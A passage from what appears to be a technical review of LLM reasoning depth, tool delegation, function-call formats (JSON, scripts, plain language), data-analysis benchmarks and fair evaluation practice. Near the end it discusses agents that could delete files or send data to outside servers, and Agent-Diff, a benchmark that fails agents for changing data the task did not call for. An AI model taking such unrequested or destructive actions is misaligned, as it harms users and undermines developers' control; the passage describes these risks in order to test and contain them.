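|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.2% | 20.8% | 76.1% | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 78.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.7% | 35.8% | 88.3% | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.2% | 38.1% | 91.4% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 93.6% | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 29.8% | 85.2% | 28 |
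| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 33.4% | 87.9% | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.2% | 43.1% | 91.7% | 28 |
| o3 | 38.4% | 44.7% | 92.8% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 93.1% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 48.3% | 94.2% | 31 |

The solver raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%. Encouraging longer reasoning added about one point. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions also added about one point on these deep puzzles, but six points on the shallowest ones.

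The horizon is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Llama-3.3-70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o but scored lower on the deep puzzles, so its accuracy must drop more sharply beyond 28 swaps.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in seven other task families. Four were synthetic and involved simulating simple state machines, computing long chains of modular arithmetic, evaluating logic circuits, and tracing variables through Python code. The other three used existing benchmarks for software bugs, website navigation, and SQL queries that join at least three tables. On the SQL tasks, GPT-4o scored 31.4% in text and 88.9% with a tool, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.2% and 93.1%. They tested only four models on the three benchmark-based families, with horizons from 19 to 30.

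Much of the gap is due to the tool, an exact solver. The model only had to pass it the puzzle's start and target orders and report the answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the result is therefore an upper bound on the gain from delegation. The models still failed on 6% to 24% of the deep puzzles because of formatting or copying errors.

The study has no condition like *PAL*'s, in which the model writes the program itself. That would have been a useful test because the program is short. It can repeatedly swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target, and each swap brings the list one step closer to it. It is also unclear what the tool did on software bugs, since the printed tool prompt describes only a search solver.

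### Errors that grow with depth

A constant error rate doesn't fit GPT-4o's results. Guo and colleagues instead let the chance of an error at step d grow with d:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ sets how quickly errors increase, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still keep good track of its own earlier work. Adding up the errors over m steps gives an upper limit on the probability that all of them are right:

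P(all m steps right) ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1) / 2L)

For GPT-4o, ε₀ is 0.02 and γ/L is 0.001, so the chance of an error is about 2% at the first step and 5% at the thirtieth.

| Depth | Constant 2% error | Growing error | GPT-4o, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 78% | 78% |
| 30 | 55% | 35% | 34% |

The match is close partly because the researchers chose the values to fit GPT-4o's accuracy curve. With these values, the limit reaches 50% at about 22 steps.

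The 50% threshold is low for most analytical work. If a developer needs 95% reliability, the same formula gives a horizon of 2.4 steps. A tool can also help on tasks shorter than the horizon. The solver beat chain-of-thought at every depth, including puzzles of ten swaps or fewer, where GPT-4o scored 94.2% with the solver and 87.5% without it.

### What the attention theory assumes

Guo and colleagues attribute the growing errors to *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes the next one. They argue that as the reasoning gets longer, the model spreads its attention more thinly and loses track of the current state.

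In five open models, attention became more spread out with each step, and accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But attention spread and accuracy both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The researchers estimate that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the theory requires. The other 89% would have to come from the model paying less attention to the tokens that record the state, which they didn't measure.

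Several other parts are assumptions or loose fits:

- The data determine only the ratio γ/L. The researchers chose the separate values, 0.15 and 150.
- Their formula for how much information attention can carry allows about 18,400 bits for a model of roughly GPT-4o's size. A puzzle of 16 items needs about 44, so total capacity can't be what limits the model.
- They report that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's internal width, based on four models. The total number of parameters fits those four models just as well.
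- The claim that training can't overcome the limit rests on fine-tuning one model with 8 billion parameters.

The measurements are better supported than the explanation for them. Accuracy fell with depth in every model, and a model was almost three times as likely to make an error right after another error as after a correct step. Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 reduced its horizon only from 28 to 27, so running out of context doesn't explain the failures.

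### Do newer models get further?

In Guo and colleagues' results, release dates matter less than whether a model is trained to reason. The model with the longest horizon, o3-mini, was released in January 2025, while the newest, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, reached only 27. But they class Opus 4.5 as a general-purpose model, and they ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort and treat the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds. Replies were also limited to 8,192 visible tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest solutions.

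Sinha and colleagues found much larger differences between models when they measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 could not exceed six without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, exceeded 100. Under the pⁿ formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

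Addition is easier than the swapping puzzle because the model tracks only one number and can add the terms in any order, while the puzzle requires it to know the position of every item after every swap. Still, a range from six steps to over 2,000 among models with broadly similar designs is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling of about 30. How far a model gets depends on the task and on how much it reasons. Neither study includes a model released in 2026, so the range of 19 to 31 steps probably understates what current reasoning models can do.

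### Data analysis with and without tools

In an early comparison on professional questions, Harvel, Bivort Haiek and colleagues asked GPT-4 sixteen questions about Microsoft's acquisitions, such as which three were the largest between 2020 and 2022 (*Can LLMs Answer Investment Banking Questions?*, 2024).

| What GPT-4 had | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The question only | 1 |
| The relevant data, pasted into the prompt | 2 |
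| A function that retrieves deals by date or company | 10 |
| The same function and one for writing a plan | 9 |
| An SQL engine | 10 |
| An SQL engine and a function that finds similar terms | 12 |
| Retrieval of chosen columns, a table schema and a plan | 12 |

The retrieval function does no arithmetic, so exact calculation can't explain the jump from 2 to 10. More likely, the model did better with a short, relevant table than with a long prompt. When the function returned only news articles and press releases, GPT-4 got just 3 questions right.

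The SQL engine's own contribution is visible in the questions that ask for a list, where GPT-4 with SQL missed 20% of the items but never added a wrong one. With 16 questions, the differences between results of 9, 10 and 12 are too small to rank the methods.

Later benchmarks give every agent tools and include no runs without them, so their scores measure how well models use tools, not how much the tools help. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) has 450 questions from the payments company Adyen. The agent gets a Python environment, a table of about 138,000 transactions and a manual of fee rules. Without a tool to read the table, a model would have little information to work with.

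The easy questions mostly use one table, and the hard ones combine several sources with rules from the manual. Of the original models, OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the hard questions, getting 14.55% of them right, compared with 76.39% of the easy ones. The researchers call their scores a lower bound because they didn't tune the prompts. Some reasoning models scored close to 0% with the ReAct prompt, so the researchers used a different prompt for them.

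*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) reports that credible named entries on the DABStep leaderboard score 20% to 26% on the hard questions, including one with GPT-5.4 at 22.2%. The 378 hard questions are variations on 23 originals, with different merchants or months, so an agent that misunderstands one rule can get many questions wrong. According to Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, the leaderboard of checked results is closed to new entries and a second version is coming.

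For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies that build data agents, then tested agents on messier data. Each of their 104 questions draws on at least two databases. Some databases write the same identifier differently, and some store the needed value inside a sentence. On a single attempt, GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. Even with five attempts at each question, no agent found the right answer to more than 70% of them.

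Better data preparation can raise such scores a lot. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) reports 94.67% on this benchmark for its own system, 84.13% for a conventional version of that system, and 55.51% for a reference agent using Claude Opus 4.6. The paper attributes the roughly ten-point gap between the two versions to working out which records refer to the same thing, and choosing the relevant evidence, before the model starts to reason. The test covered 270 attempts, about half the 520 needed to try each of the 104 questions five times, so the scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 57%.

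Other recent benchmarks also make finding the data part of the task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tests models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on KramaBench and HybridDeepResearch. KramaBench's questions cover large collections of irregular files. In HybridDeepResearch, the agent gets no schema and has to discover the tables by querying.

### Choosing the right calculation

A program will run a calculation even if it is the wrong one for the question. For example, someone who wants the company's overall growth rate might average the three regional rates, 15%, 10% and 20%, and get 15%. The company actually grew 13.1%, from 145 to 164 million.

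Ma and colleagues found this kind of mistake in their agents. One, for example, averaged the average ratings of books instead of the underlying ratings. They had GPT-5 classify 196 failed runs. Among runs that finished with a wrong answer, 57% had implemented a sound plan incorrectly, 31% had a plan that could not have worked, and only 11% had used the wrong data. A second model, GPT-5.4, put the first two groups at 44% and 42%, so both seem common, but it is unclear which is more common.

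Many of the implementation errors came from text-matching patterns. On a set of cancer records, a pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". On patent records, the agents' patterns missed dates written as "March the 18th, 2019", and no agent answered any of the three patent questions. The software ran these patterns exactly as written, but a model reading the sentences would probably have understood the date. Handing software a task that depends on meaning can therefore make the result worse.

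Writing the right query also requires knowing what the data mean. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* explains that *DABstep*'s hard questions don't need unusual SQL. An agent that reads the table structure and writes ordinary SQL gets "a clean, wrong number", because the rules are in the manual. Egg and colleagues saw agents start calculating before they had read the section that defined the terms. The agents followed formulas stated outright in the manual but often missed rules that were only implied.

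*SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for building such benchmarks, found that some agents used a partial or outdated table, or left out part of a date or status filter. One added up five-minute sensor readings instead of using the authoritative table of daily visitor numbers. In the revenue task, a query that didn't exclude cancelled orders could overstate West's revenue and change every later step.

A model can also misuse a correct result. In one case reported by Harvel and colleagues, GPT-4 retrieved the right acquisition prices but failed to add them up. In another, their retrieval function excluded the end of the date range, as programmed, but the model used it as if the end were included. The results were missing a whole year of deals, and the model continued without correcting the error.

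Exact execution doesn't guarantee high scores. Database engines run every query in Spider 2.0-Lite, a set of 547 SQL tasks, but *Data Agents* (2026) lists one agent at 28.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Errors in the benchmark may explain some of the failures, since Ma and colleagues cite work that found errors in 62.8% of the answers in a related set, Spider 2.0-Snow.

Checks between steps can catch some of these mistakes. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a data-analysis system built to expose errors. Removing the checks it makes during an analysis lowered its *DABstep* score more than removing any other part. For the revenue task, the program could confirm that the regional figures add up to the company's published total before calculating growth rates. That would catch a missing region or a duplicated order, but not the use of the wrong year's total.

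## Function calls written as JSON, program code or plain language

An agent that can write a program to do its arithmetic can also write one that makes its function calls. Alternatively, the model can name the functions it needs in plain English and leave the rest to the developer's software.

### The revenue task in three forms

Suppose the revenue figures are in a database, and `get_revenue` returns one region's figures for both years. An agent that uses JSON starts with three calls in one reply:

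```json
{"name": "get_revenue", "arguments": {"region": "North"}}
{"name": "get_revenue", "arguments": {"region": "South"}}
{"name": "get_revenue", "arguments": {"region": "West"}}
```

The model reads the six figures and copies them into a call to `percent_change`. It then reads the growth rates and copies the highest one, along with last year's figures, into a call to `calculate`. The task takes four replies, including the final answer.

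With programmatic tool calling, the model writes one script:

```python
regions = ["North", "South", "West"]
rows = [get_revenue(region=r) for r in regions]
last = [row["last_year"] for row in rows]
this = [row["this_year"] for row in rows]
growth = percent_change(before=last, after=this)
best = max(growth)
print(regions[growth.index(best)], sum(last) * (1 + best / 100))
```

The script prints West and 174, and the model needs one more reply to put the result in a sentence. The model still sends the script as the argument of an ordinary function call, but the call's schema only requires the argument to be text. Constrained decoding therefore can't prevent a misspelled function name inside the script, which causes an error when the code runs.

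The plain-language form comes from Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*. The model writes a line of thinking and then a verdict on every available function:

```
Thinking: The question is about growth, so I need the figures and the rates.
Get revenue -- YES
Percent change -- YES
Calculate -- YES
Submit answer -- NO
Assessment finished.
```

A short program finds each YES and runs the matching function, and a second model call usually writes the reply. The list contains no region names or numbers, so the developer's software would have to decide what to look up. Johnson and colleagues think the format could include arguments too, but they tested only functions that take none.

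### Chains, parallel calls and long results

In a chain of function calls, each call uses the output of the one before. With JSON, each call takes a separate reply, because the model has to see a result before it can copy it into the next call. A script passes the value along in a variable, which avoids the extra replies and rules out copying errors.

But the model writes the script before it sees any results. If the database stored West's revenue in thousands and the other regions' in millions, the script would add 40, 80 and 25,000 as if they were in the same unit. An agent that read the rows first might notice the mismatch. An agent that writes code can do this by printing the rows in one script and calculating in the next.

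Parallel calls, like the three lookups above, don't depend on each other. In JSON the model writes out every call, so 300 regions would need 300 messages. The script only needs a longer list of regions, or a function that returns the list. The plain-language form can select several functions at once, but it can't request the same function for three different regions.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives long tool results as the main reason for programmatic tool calling. Its example asks which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. With JSON calls, over 2,000 expense items enter the model's context, and the model has to add them up itself. With programmatic tool calling, a script adds up the items and prints the two or three people who overspent, and the model reads only that output.

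In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, calling functions from a script reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark listed as "GIA", presumably GAIA. Anthropic expects little benefit for single calls, short results, and tasks where the model should reason about everything the functions return. The revenue task has only six numbers, so a script would mainly reduce the number of model replies.

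A script also depends on the format of the data that functions return. The script above fails if the fields in each row are not called `last_year` and `this_year`, whereas a model that makes a JSON call and reads the row as text can handle almost any layout. Anthropic therefore advises developers to document what each function returns, as well as its arguments.

JSON calls have a similar problem with arguments, because a schema can require a date as text without showing which format the function expects. Adding sample calls to the function descriptions raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's tests with complicated arguments.

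### CodeAct

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, introduced CodeAct, an agent whose every action is a piece of Python. They compared it with JSON calls and with text in a fixed layout, using 17 models and 82 tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning. Most tasks needed several functions, and the prompts gave no worked examples. These are the success rates for five of the commercial models:

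| Model | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Instant | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% |

Code did best, or tied for best, with 12 of the 17 models. Most of the gain probably came from combining calls. On a separate test with one call per question, GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with code.

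The rules of the larger test also favoured code. Each agent had at most ten turns, and a run ended early only when the agent submitted the right answer, so it could try again after a wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with JSON, which left the code agent more room for second attempts.

### Fourteen newer models

Patel, Sen and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026), using 309 tasks from BFCL and models released between November 2024 and July 2026. A model passes a task only if it makes every required call with the right arguments. They also ran a test on 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls.

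| Model | BFCL, JSON | BFCL, script | Chains, JSON | Chains, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 80.8% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
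| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | 98.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | 98.1% | 96.2% |

On the BFCL tasks, scripts matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models and raised those models' average from 78.0% to 82.3%. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with scripts. Across all 14 models, scripts averaged 77.0% and JSON averaged 78.6%.

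All three losses occurred because the models wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a line break, which made Python reject any script longer than one line. Patel and colleagues had told the models to use real line breaks, and they interpret the failure as a gap in ability that newer generations have closed. But GPT-5.4-mini had the problem, and it is newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't.

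The way the scripts reached Python may have contributed. In the main test, the model had to quote its script inside a shell command, which was itself a string inside a function call, so it could easily add one layer of escaping too many. In the paper's example from the chain test, the script goes straight to a Python function, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did far better with scripts on that test than on BFCL. GPT-4.1 did even worse, so escaping can't be the whole explanation. A developer who sees this error could probably fix it with a line of code that repairs the line breaks.

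The paper reports an 18.8-point advantage for scripts on chains of 12 or more calls. This advantage is based on few tasks, since only 10 of the 52 chains have 13 or more calls. Over all 52 chains, scripts did better than JSON for six models and worse for seven, with GPT-5 tied. JSON averaged 87.9% and scripts 85.3%, but without GPT-4.1, scripts lead by less than 2 points.

The functions also just returned the arguments they received instead of computing a result. If `percent_change` worked this way, it would return the six revenue figures instead of 15, 10 and 20, and the model would have to work out the growth rates itself.

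In one of the chain tasks, the model must find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. The script in the paper calls the circumference function, ignores its output, and calculates 2 × π × 7 in Python. A model making JSON calls can't run Python, so it has to do the multiplication itself. Some of the advantage on long chains may therefore come from doing arithmetic in Python, as in program-aided reasoning, and not from the form of the calls. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures whether models write the right arguments, and that the findings may not transfer to functions whose output affects later calls.

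On 32 tasks that each needed 7 to 48 parallel calls, ten of the 14 models got every task right with both JSON and scripts. GPT-5 scored 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with scripts, because it began to leave out JSON calls when a task needed more than 13. In an extra test, Claude Sonnet 5 made every JSON call when a task needed up to 70, but never made all of them when it needed 100, though its scripts still did. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 JSON calls, so the limit depends on the model, not on JSON itself.

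The prompt for scripts is longer, but scripts also used fewer tokens than JSON once a task needed more than about 26 calls. At 48 calls, scripts used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097.

Patel and colleagues also tested prompts that describe 128 functions, most of them irrelevant. On average, JSON accuracy fell by 2.3 points, from 83.6% to 81.3%, while script accuracy rose by 5.5 points, from 72.6% to 78.1%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but scripts were still less accurate than JSON. The two largest script gains, of 35 and 23 points, came from GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4o, which both had the line-break problem, and it is unclear why irrelevant functions would help them.

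Anthropic found that large collections of functions caused bigger problems. Five common services can add 58 functions and about 55,000 tokens to a prompt before the user asks anything. When Claude Opus 4.5 could search for the functions it needed instead of reading all the descriptions, its accuracy rose from 79.5% to 88.1%. Searching for functions this way works with ordinary JSON calls.

### Choosing functions in plain language

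Both JSON and Python require a model to follow a strict syntax. Johnson and colleagues suspected that this lowers accuracy when a model chooses functions, much as a required format can lower accuracy on maths problems. They tested ten models in two settings, a music venue's customer service and a mental health chatbot. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of functions.

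| Models | JSON calls | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 69.1% | 87.5% |
| Open models | 58.7% | 84.8% |
| Closed models | 79.6% | 90.2% |

All ten models improved, but two account for much of the average gain. Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout from 38% to 72%, while the other eight gained about 12 points on average.

The 6,400 trials came from only 16 user messages per setting, which the researchers ran five times for each model, format and version of the prompt. The repeats show how consistent a model is, but not how it would handle other messages.

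The two formats differed in more than syntax. Both prompts asked the model to think first, but only the plain-language prompt required a verdict on every function. Johnson and colleagues name this checklist as one possible reason for the gain. They found that JSON calls failed more often on messages that needed several functions, which is where a checklist would help most.

A developer could get the same checklist in JSON with one call that has a true-or-false field for each function. The experiment didn't include that condition, so it can't separate the effect of plain language from the effect of the checklist.

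The wording of the instructions favoured plain language too. Under the JSON prompt, the model was to call functions only for topics "clearly mentioned", while the plain-language prompt also allowed calls for relevant topics. In one example, a customer complains that lawn seats are a little expensive and wishes there were a way to lower the cost. The correct response in the answer key is a call to the discounts function, although the customer never mentions discounts. A model that followed the JSON instructions literally would get this wrong.

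The reported 31% saving in tokens also needs caution, because the JSON condition included the function descriptions twice, once in the written instructions and once in the API's list of functions. A developer who describes each function once would save less by switching from JSON.

The format is most useful for models that can't make ordinary function calls, or can make only one at a time. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right functions 94% of the time in plain language, and GPT-OSS-120B 91%. In the revenue task, though, mistakes are more likely in the arguments, such as the wrong year's total, than in the choice of functions, and the experiment doesn't cover argument mistakes.

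### Chains over real databases

In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) tested JSON calls with functions that return real results. They took human-written questions about 11 databases, along with the SQL queries that answer them, and converted the queries into function calls in three ways. The first gives the model seven general functions, such as filtering, sorting and adding up. The second splits these into many specific functions, including a separate one to retrieve each column. The third has a ready-made function for each question.

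| Functions | Available per question | Calls needed, on average | Best model, all calls in one reply | Best ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7 | 2.7 | 7% | 15% |
| Specific | 49 | 2.9 | 16% | 17% |
| One per question | 125 | 1 | 47% | 50% |

The scores are very low for chains that average fewer than three calls and never exceed eight. Many models failed on the general functions because they didn't produce the required format for linking calls. As ReAct agents, the models got stuck repeating a step in 32% to 60% of runs with these functions.

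The general functions handle long results by saving each output to a file and returning only the file's location, which the model passes to the next function. For the revenue task, one call could save all of West's orders to a file and a second could add them up, without the model reading the orders. This gives JSON calls one of the main advantages of a script, but only if the developer builds every function to work with files.

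Function names also mattered. When the researchers replaced function and argument names with meaningless ones, the agents' scores fell to nearly zero with the general and specific functions. Scores fell by only about 3% with one function per question, where the descriptions were more detailed.

Elder and colleagues tested models from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. They also didn't let any model write SQL, although a single query can answer each question in the set. Their results show that those models had trouble chaining JSON calls, but not how much easier writing code would have been.

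### Ready-made functions and self-written code

*TIR-Bench* allows a closer look at the choice between a function and code, in a task where the model has to find out how far an image has been turned. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *TIR-Bench*, gave models either a `rotate` function that needs only an angle or the chance to write the rotation code themselves. One prompt contained only the question, and another told the model to try every angle among the answer choices. The table shows the average number of calls or scripts per problem:

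| Model | Function, question only | Function, told to try every angle | Own code, question only | Own code, told to try every angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 4.68 | 1.32 | 3.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 2.87 | 3.43 | 2.68 |
| o3 | 0.33 | 3.59 | 6.05 | 5.76 |

When the prompt contained only the question, the OpenAI models wrote code but almost never used the ready-made function. Most models were most accurate when the prompt told them to try every angle. An evaluator who gave models the function without a hint would mostly have measured whether they thought to use it.

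Code helps elsewhere in the benchmark, which has 1,215 questions about images. o3 answered 46.0% of them correctly with a code interpreter and 26.9% without. On puzzles that ask for an odd character in a large grid, the interpreter raised its score from 4% to 64%. For one jigsaw puzzle, o3 wrote a program that tried more than 36,000 arrangements before finding the right one. Making a separate JSON call for each arrangement would be impractical.

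Code alone isn't always enough. On questions about how much of a picture an object covers, o3's score fell slightly with the code interpreter, from 34.2% to 31.7%. Li and colleagues explain that the task calls for a segmentation model, which outlines objects, and o3 had no way to run one. A single ready-made function could have let o3 run such a model.

### Fixed functions or a sandbox

With a fixed set of functions, the developer decides in advance what the agent can do. If `get_revenue` only reads data, the agent might ask for the wrong region but can't change a figure. It also can't ask for monthly revenue or leave out cancelled orders unless the developer planned for that. Elder and colleagues ran into this limit when converting their SQL queries. They left out nested queries and complex combinations of conditions, partly because these are hard to turn into a single sequence of calls.

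An agent that can run any Python code doesn't have this limit, but it could also delete files or send the revenue figures to an outside server. The developer therefore needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the code can reach.

Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling combines the two approaches. The script runs in a sandbox and can call a developer's function only if the developer has marked it as callable from code. Each call pauses the script and goes to the developer's software, which can check the call before running it. Anthropic suggests marking functions that are safe to repeat. A function that emails a report isn't safe to repeat, because if a script fails after sending the email, the agent may fix the error and run the whole script again.

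A sandbox contains the damage but doesn't show whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests for this. Its agents write code that works with copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and the container sends all network traffic to these copies. A program compares the stored data before and after each run, and the agent fails if it changed anything the task didn't call for, even if it also did what the user asked.

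DeepSeek-V3.2 did best of the nine models, passing 76% of the 224 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 50% and Llama 4 Scout 29%. Pysklo and colleagues didn't test agents that use JSON calls, so these results don't show whether code leads to more unwanted changes. The same check would work for either form, and in the revenue task it would catch an agent that gave the right answer but overwrote West's figures.

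## How to compare the strategies fairly

Many of the conflicting results on formats, loops and tools come from comparisons in which one strategy had a better prompt, a bigger budget or a more lenient grader. Experimenters can keep all three equal across strategies.

### Matching the instructions

If only the function-calling prompt for the revenue task includes the sentence "Compare growth rates, not amounts," function calling may score higher because that sentence prevents the most common mistake, not because the model can call functions.

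Fan's prose control avoided this problem by asking for the same analysis as the detailed JSON prompt. Fan's "reason first, format later" prompt had no such control. It was 522 characters long and divided the work into two phases, while the plain chain-of-thought prompt was 82 characters long. GPT-4o scored about 5 points higher with the longer prompt, and Fan suspects that the two-phase instructions helped by themselves. The gap could also be due to chance (paired test, p = 0.57).

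How closely prompts should match depends on the purpose of the comparison. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a network of nine countries and the European Union for third-party evaluators, recommends always scoring models the same way. It recommends identical prompts and settings to test which prompt works better, but a prompt suited to each model to test what that model can do.

### Matching the budget

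A tree search that makes hundreds of calls should beat a single chain of thought, so a more informative comparison is with a method given the same budget, such as a vote over many chains. Setting the budget in tokens is different from setting it in money. Providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, and an agent resends its conversation with every request. An agent that makes many short calls can therefore use far more tokens than one long reasoning trace and cost about the same.

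A single fixed token budget can also favour whichever strategy needs fewer tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested agents at budgets from small to very large. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. About 8% of the tasks in the cybersecurity suite were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

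Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. The cybersecurity tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time grew from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reached the same conclusion, and likened testing a model with a small budget and a single submission to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

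AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can do that on the revenue task, but the task is so short that most strategies would probably stop improving after a few hundred tokens. For a version with 300 regions, a fair comparison would need to plot each strategy's performance against the tokens it uses.

### Unreadable answers and wrong answers

A grader can turn a formatting problem into an apparent reasoning failure. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions like the revenue task twice, once in free text and once in JSON:

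| Outcome | Free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Right and readable | 84 | 70 |
| Right, but with extra text around the JSON | 0 | 8 |
| Cut off by the token limit | 0 | 6 |
| Complete and wrong | 16 | 16 |

Strict grading gives a format penalty of 14 points. Lenient grading, which accepts the eight answers with extra text, gives 6. Leaving out the replies that hit the limit gives 78 right answers out of 94, or 83%, and reduces the penalty to 1 point. That last figure understates the penalty for JSON, because harder questions need longer replies and are more likely to hit the limit. Evaluators who publish all four rows let readers choose the score that matches their use.

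Fan's program looked for the final answer in the JSON and, if it couldn't find one, took the last number in the reply. About half of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies hit the token limit, so the program would have graded whatever number came last in them, and a truncated reply would have looked like a wrong answer. Fan reports that no successfully generated reply failed answer extraction, but this doesn't establish Fan's conclusion that all the accuracy differences reflect real reasoning errors.

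METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It found the error by reading transcripts of tasks on which one scaffold did much worse than another.

### Tuning each strategy equally

Researchers often spend far more time tuning their own method than the baseline. Picking the best of many prompts can then create a gap in scores even if the methods are equally accurate. Suppose ten prompts for the new method all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the researcher tries each on 50 questions. Chance alone gives these scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so if they vary independently, the best of the ten will score around 80% on average. A baseline with the same true accuracy but only one prompt will average 70%. The 10-point advantage disappears when the researcher runs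 the winning prompt on new questions.

NAAIMES calls tuning on the questions used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions three ways:

- an exploratory set of two to five questions for trying things by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, that nobody looks at until the tuning is finished

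It also asks evaluators to record each setting they tried and why they dropped it. When comparing strategies, these records should show that each strategy got about the same number of attempts, which wasn't the case in Bogavelli and colleagues' study of office agents.

### How many problems settle a difference

Fan's test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems shows how little a gap of several points can mean. Opus solved 128 problems in free text and 121 in JSON:

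| | Right in JSON | Wrong in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in free text** | 118 | 10 |
| **Wrong in free text** | 3 | 2 |

Opus got the same result with both formats on 120 problems, so these don't help show which format is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 13, which Opus solved with one format but not the other. If the format made no difference, either format would be equally likely to be the one that worked on each of these problems.

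Thirteen tosses can come out in 2¹³ = 8,192 ways. Three or fewer of them land on the JSON side in 1 + 13 + 78 + 286 = 378 of those ways. An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the number:

p = 2 × 378 / 8,192 = 0.092

A split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time if the format had no effect, which misses the usual 5% threshold. A split of 11 to 2 would have given p = 0.022, so counting one problem differently, perhaps because the grader misread an answer, would have made the result significant.

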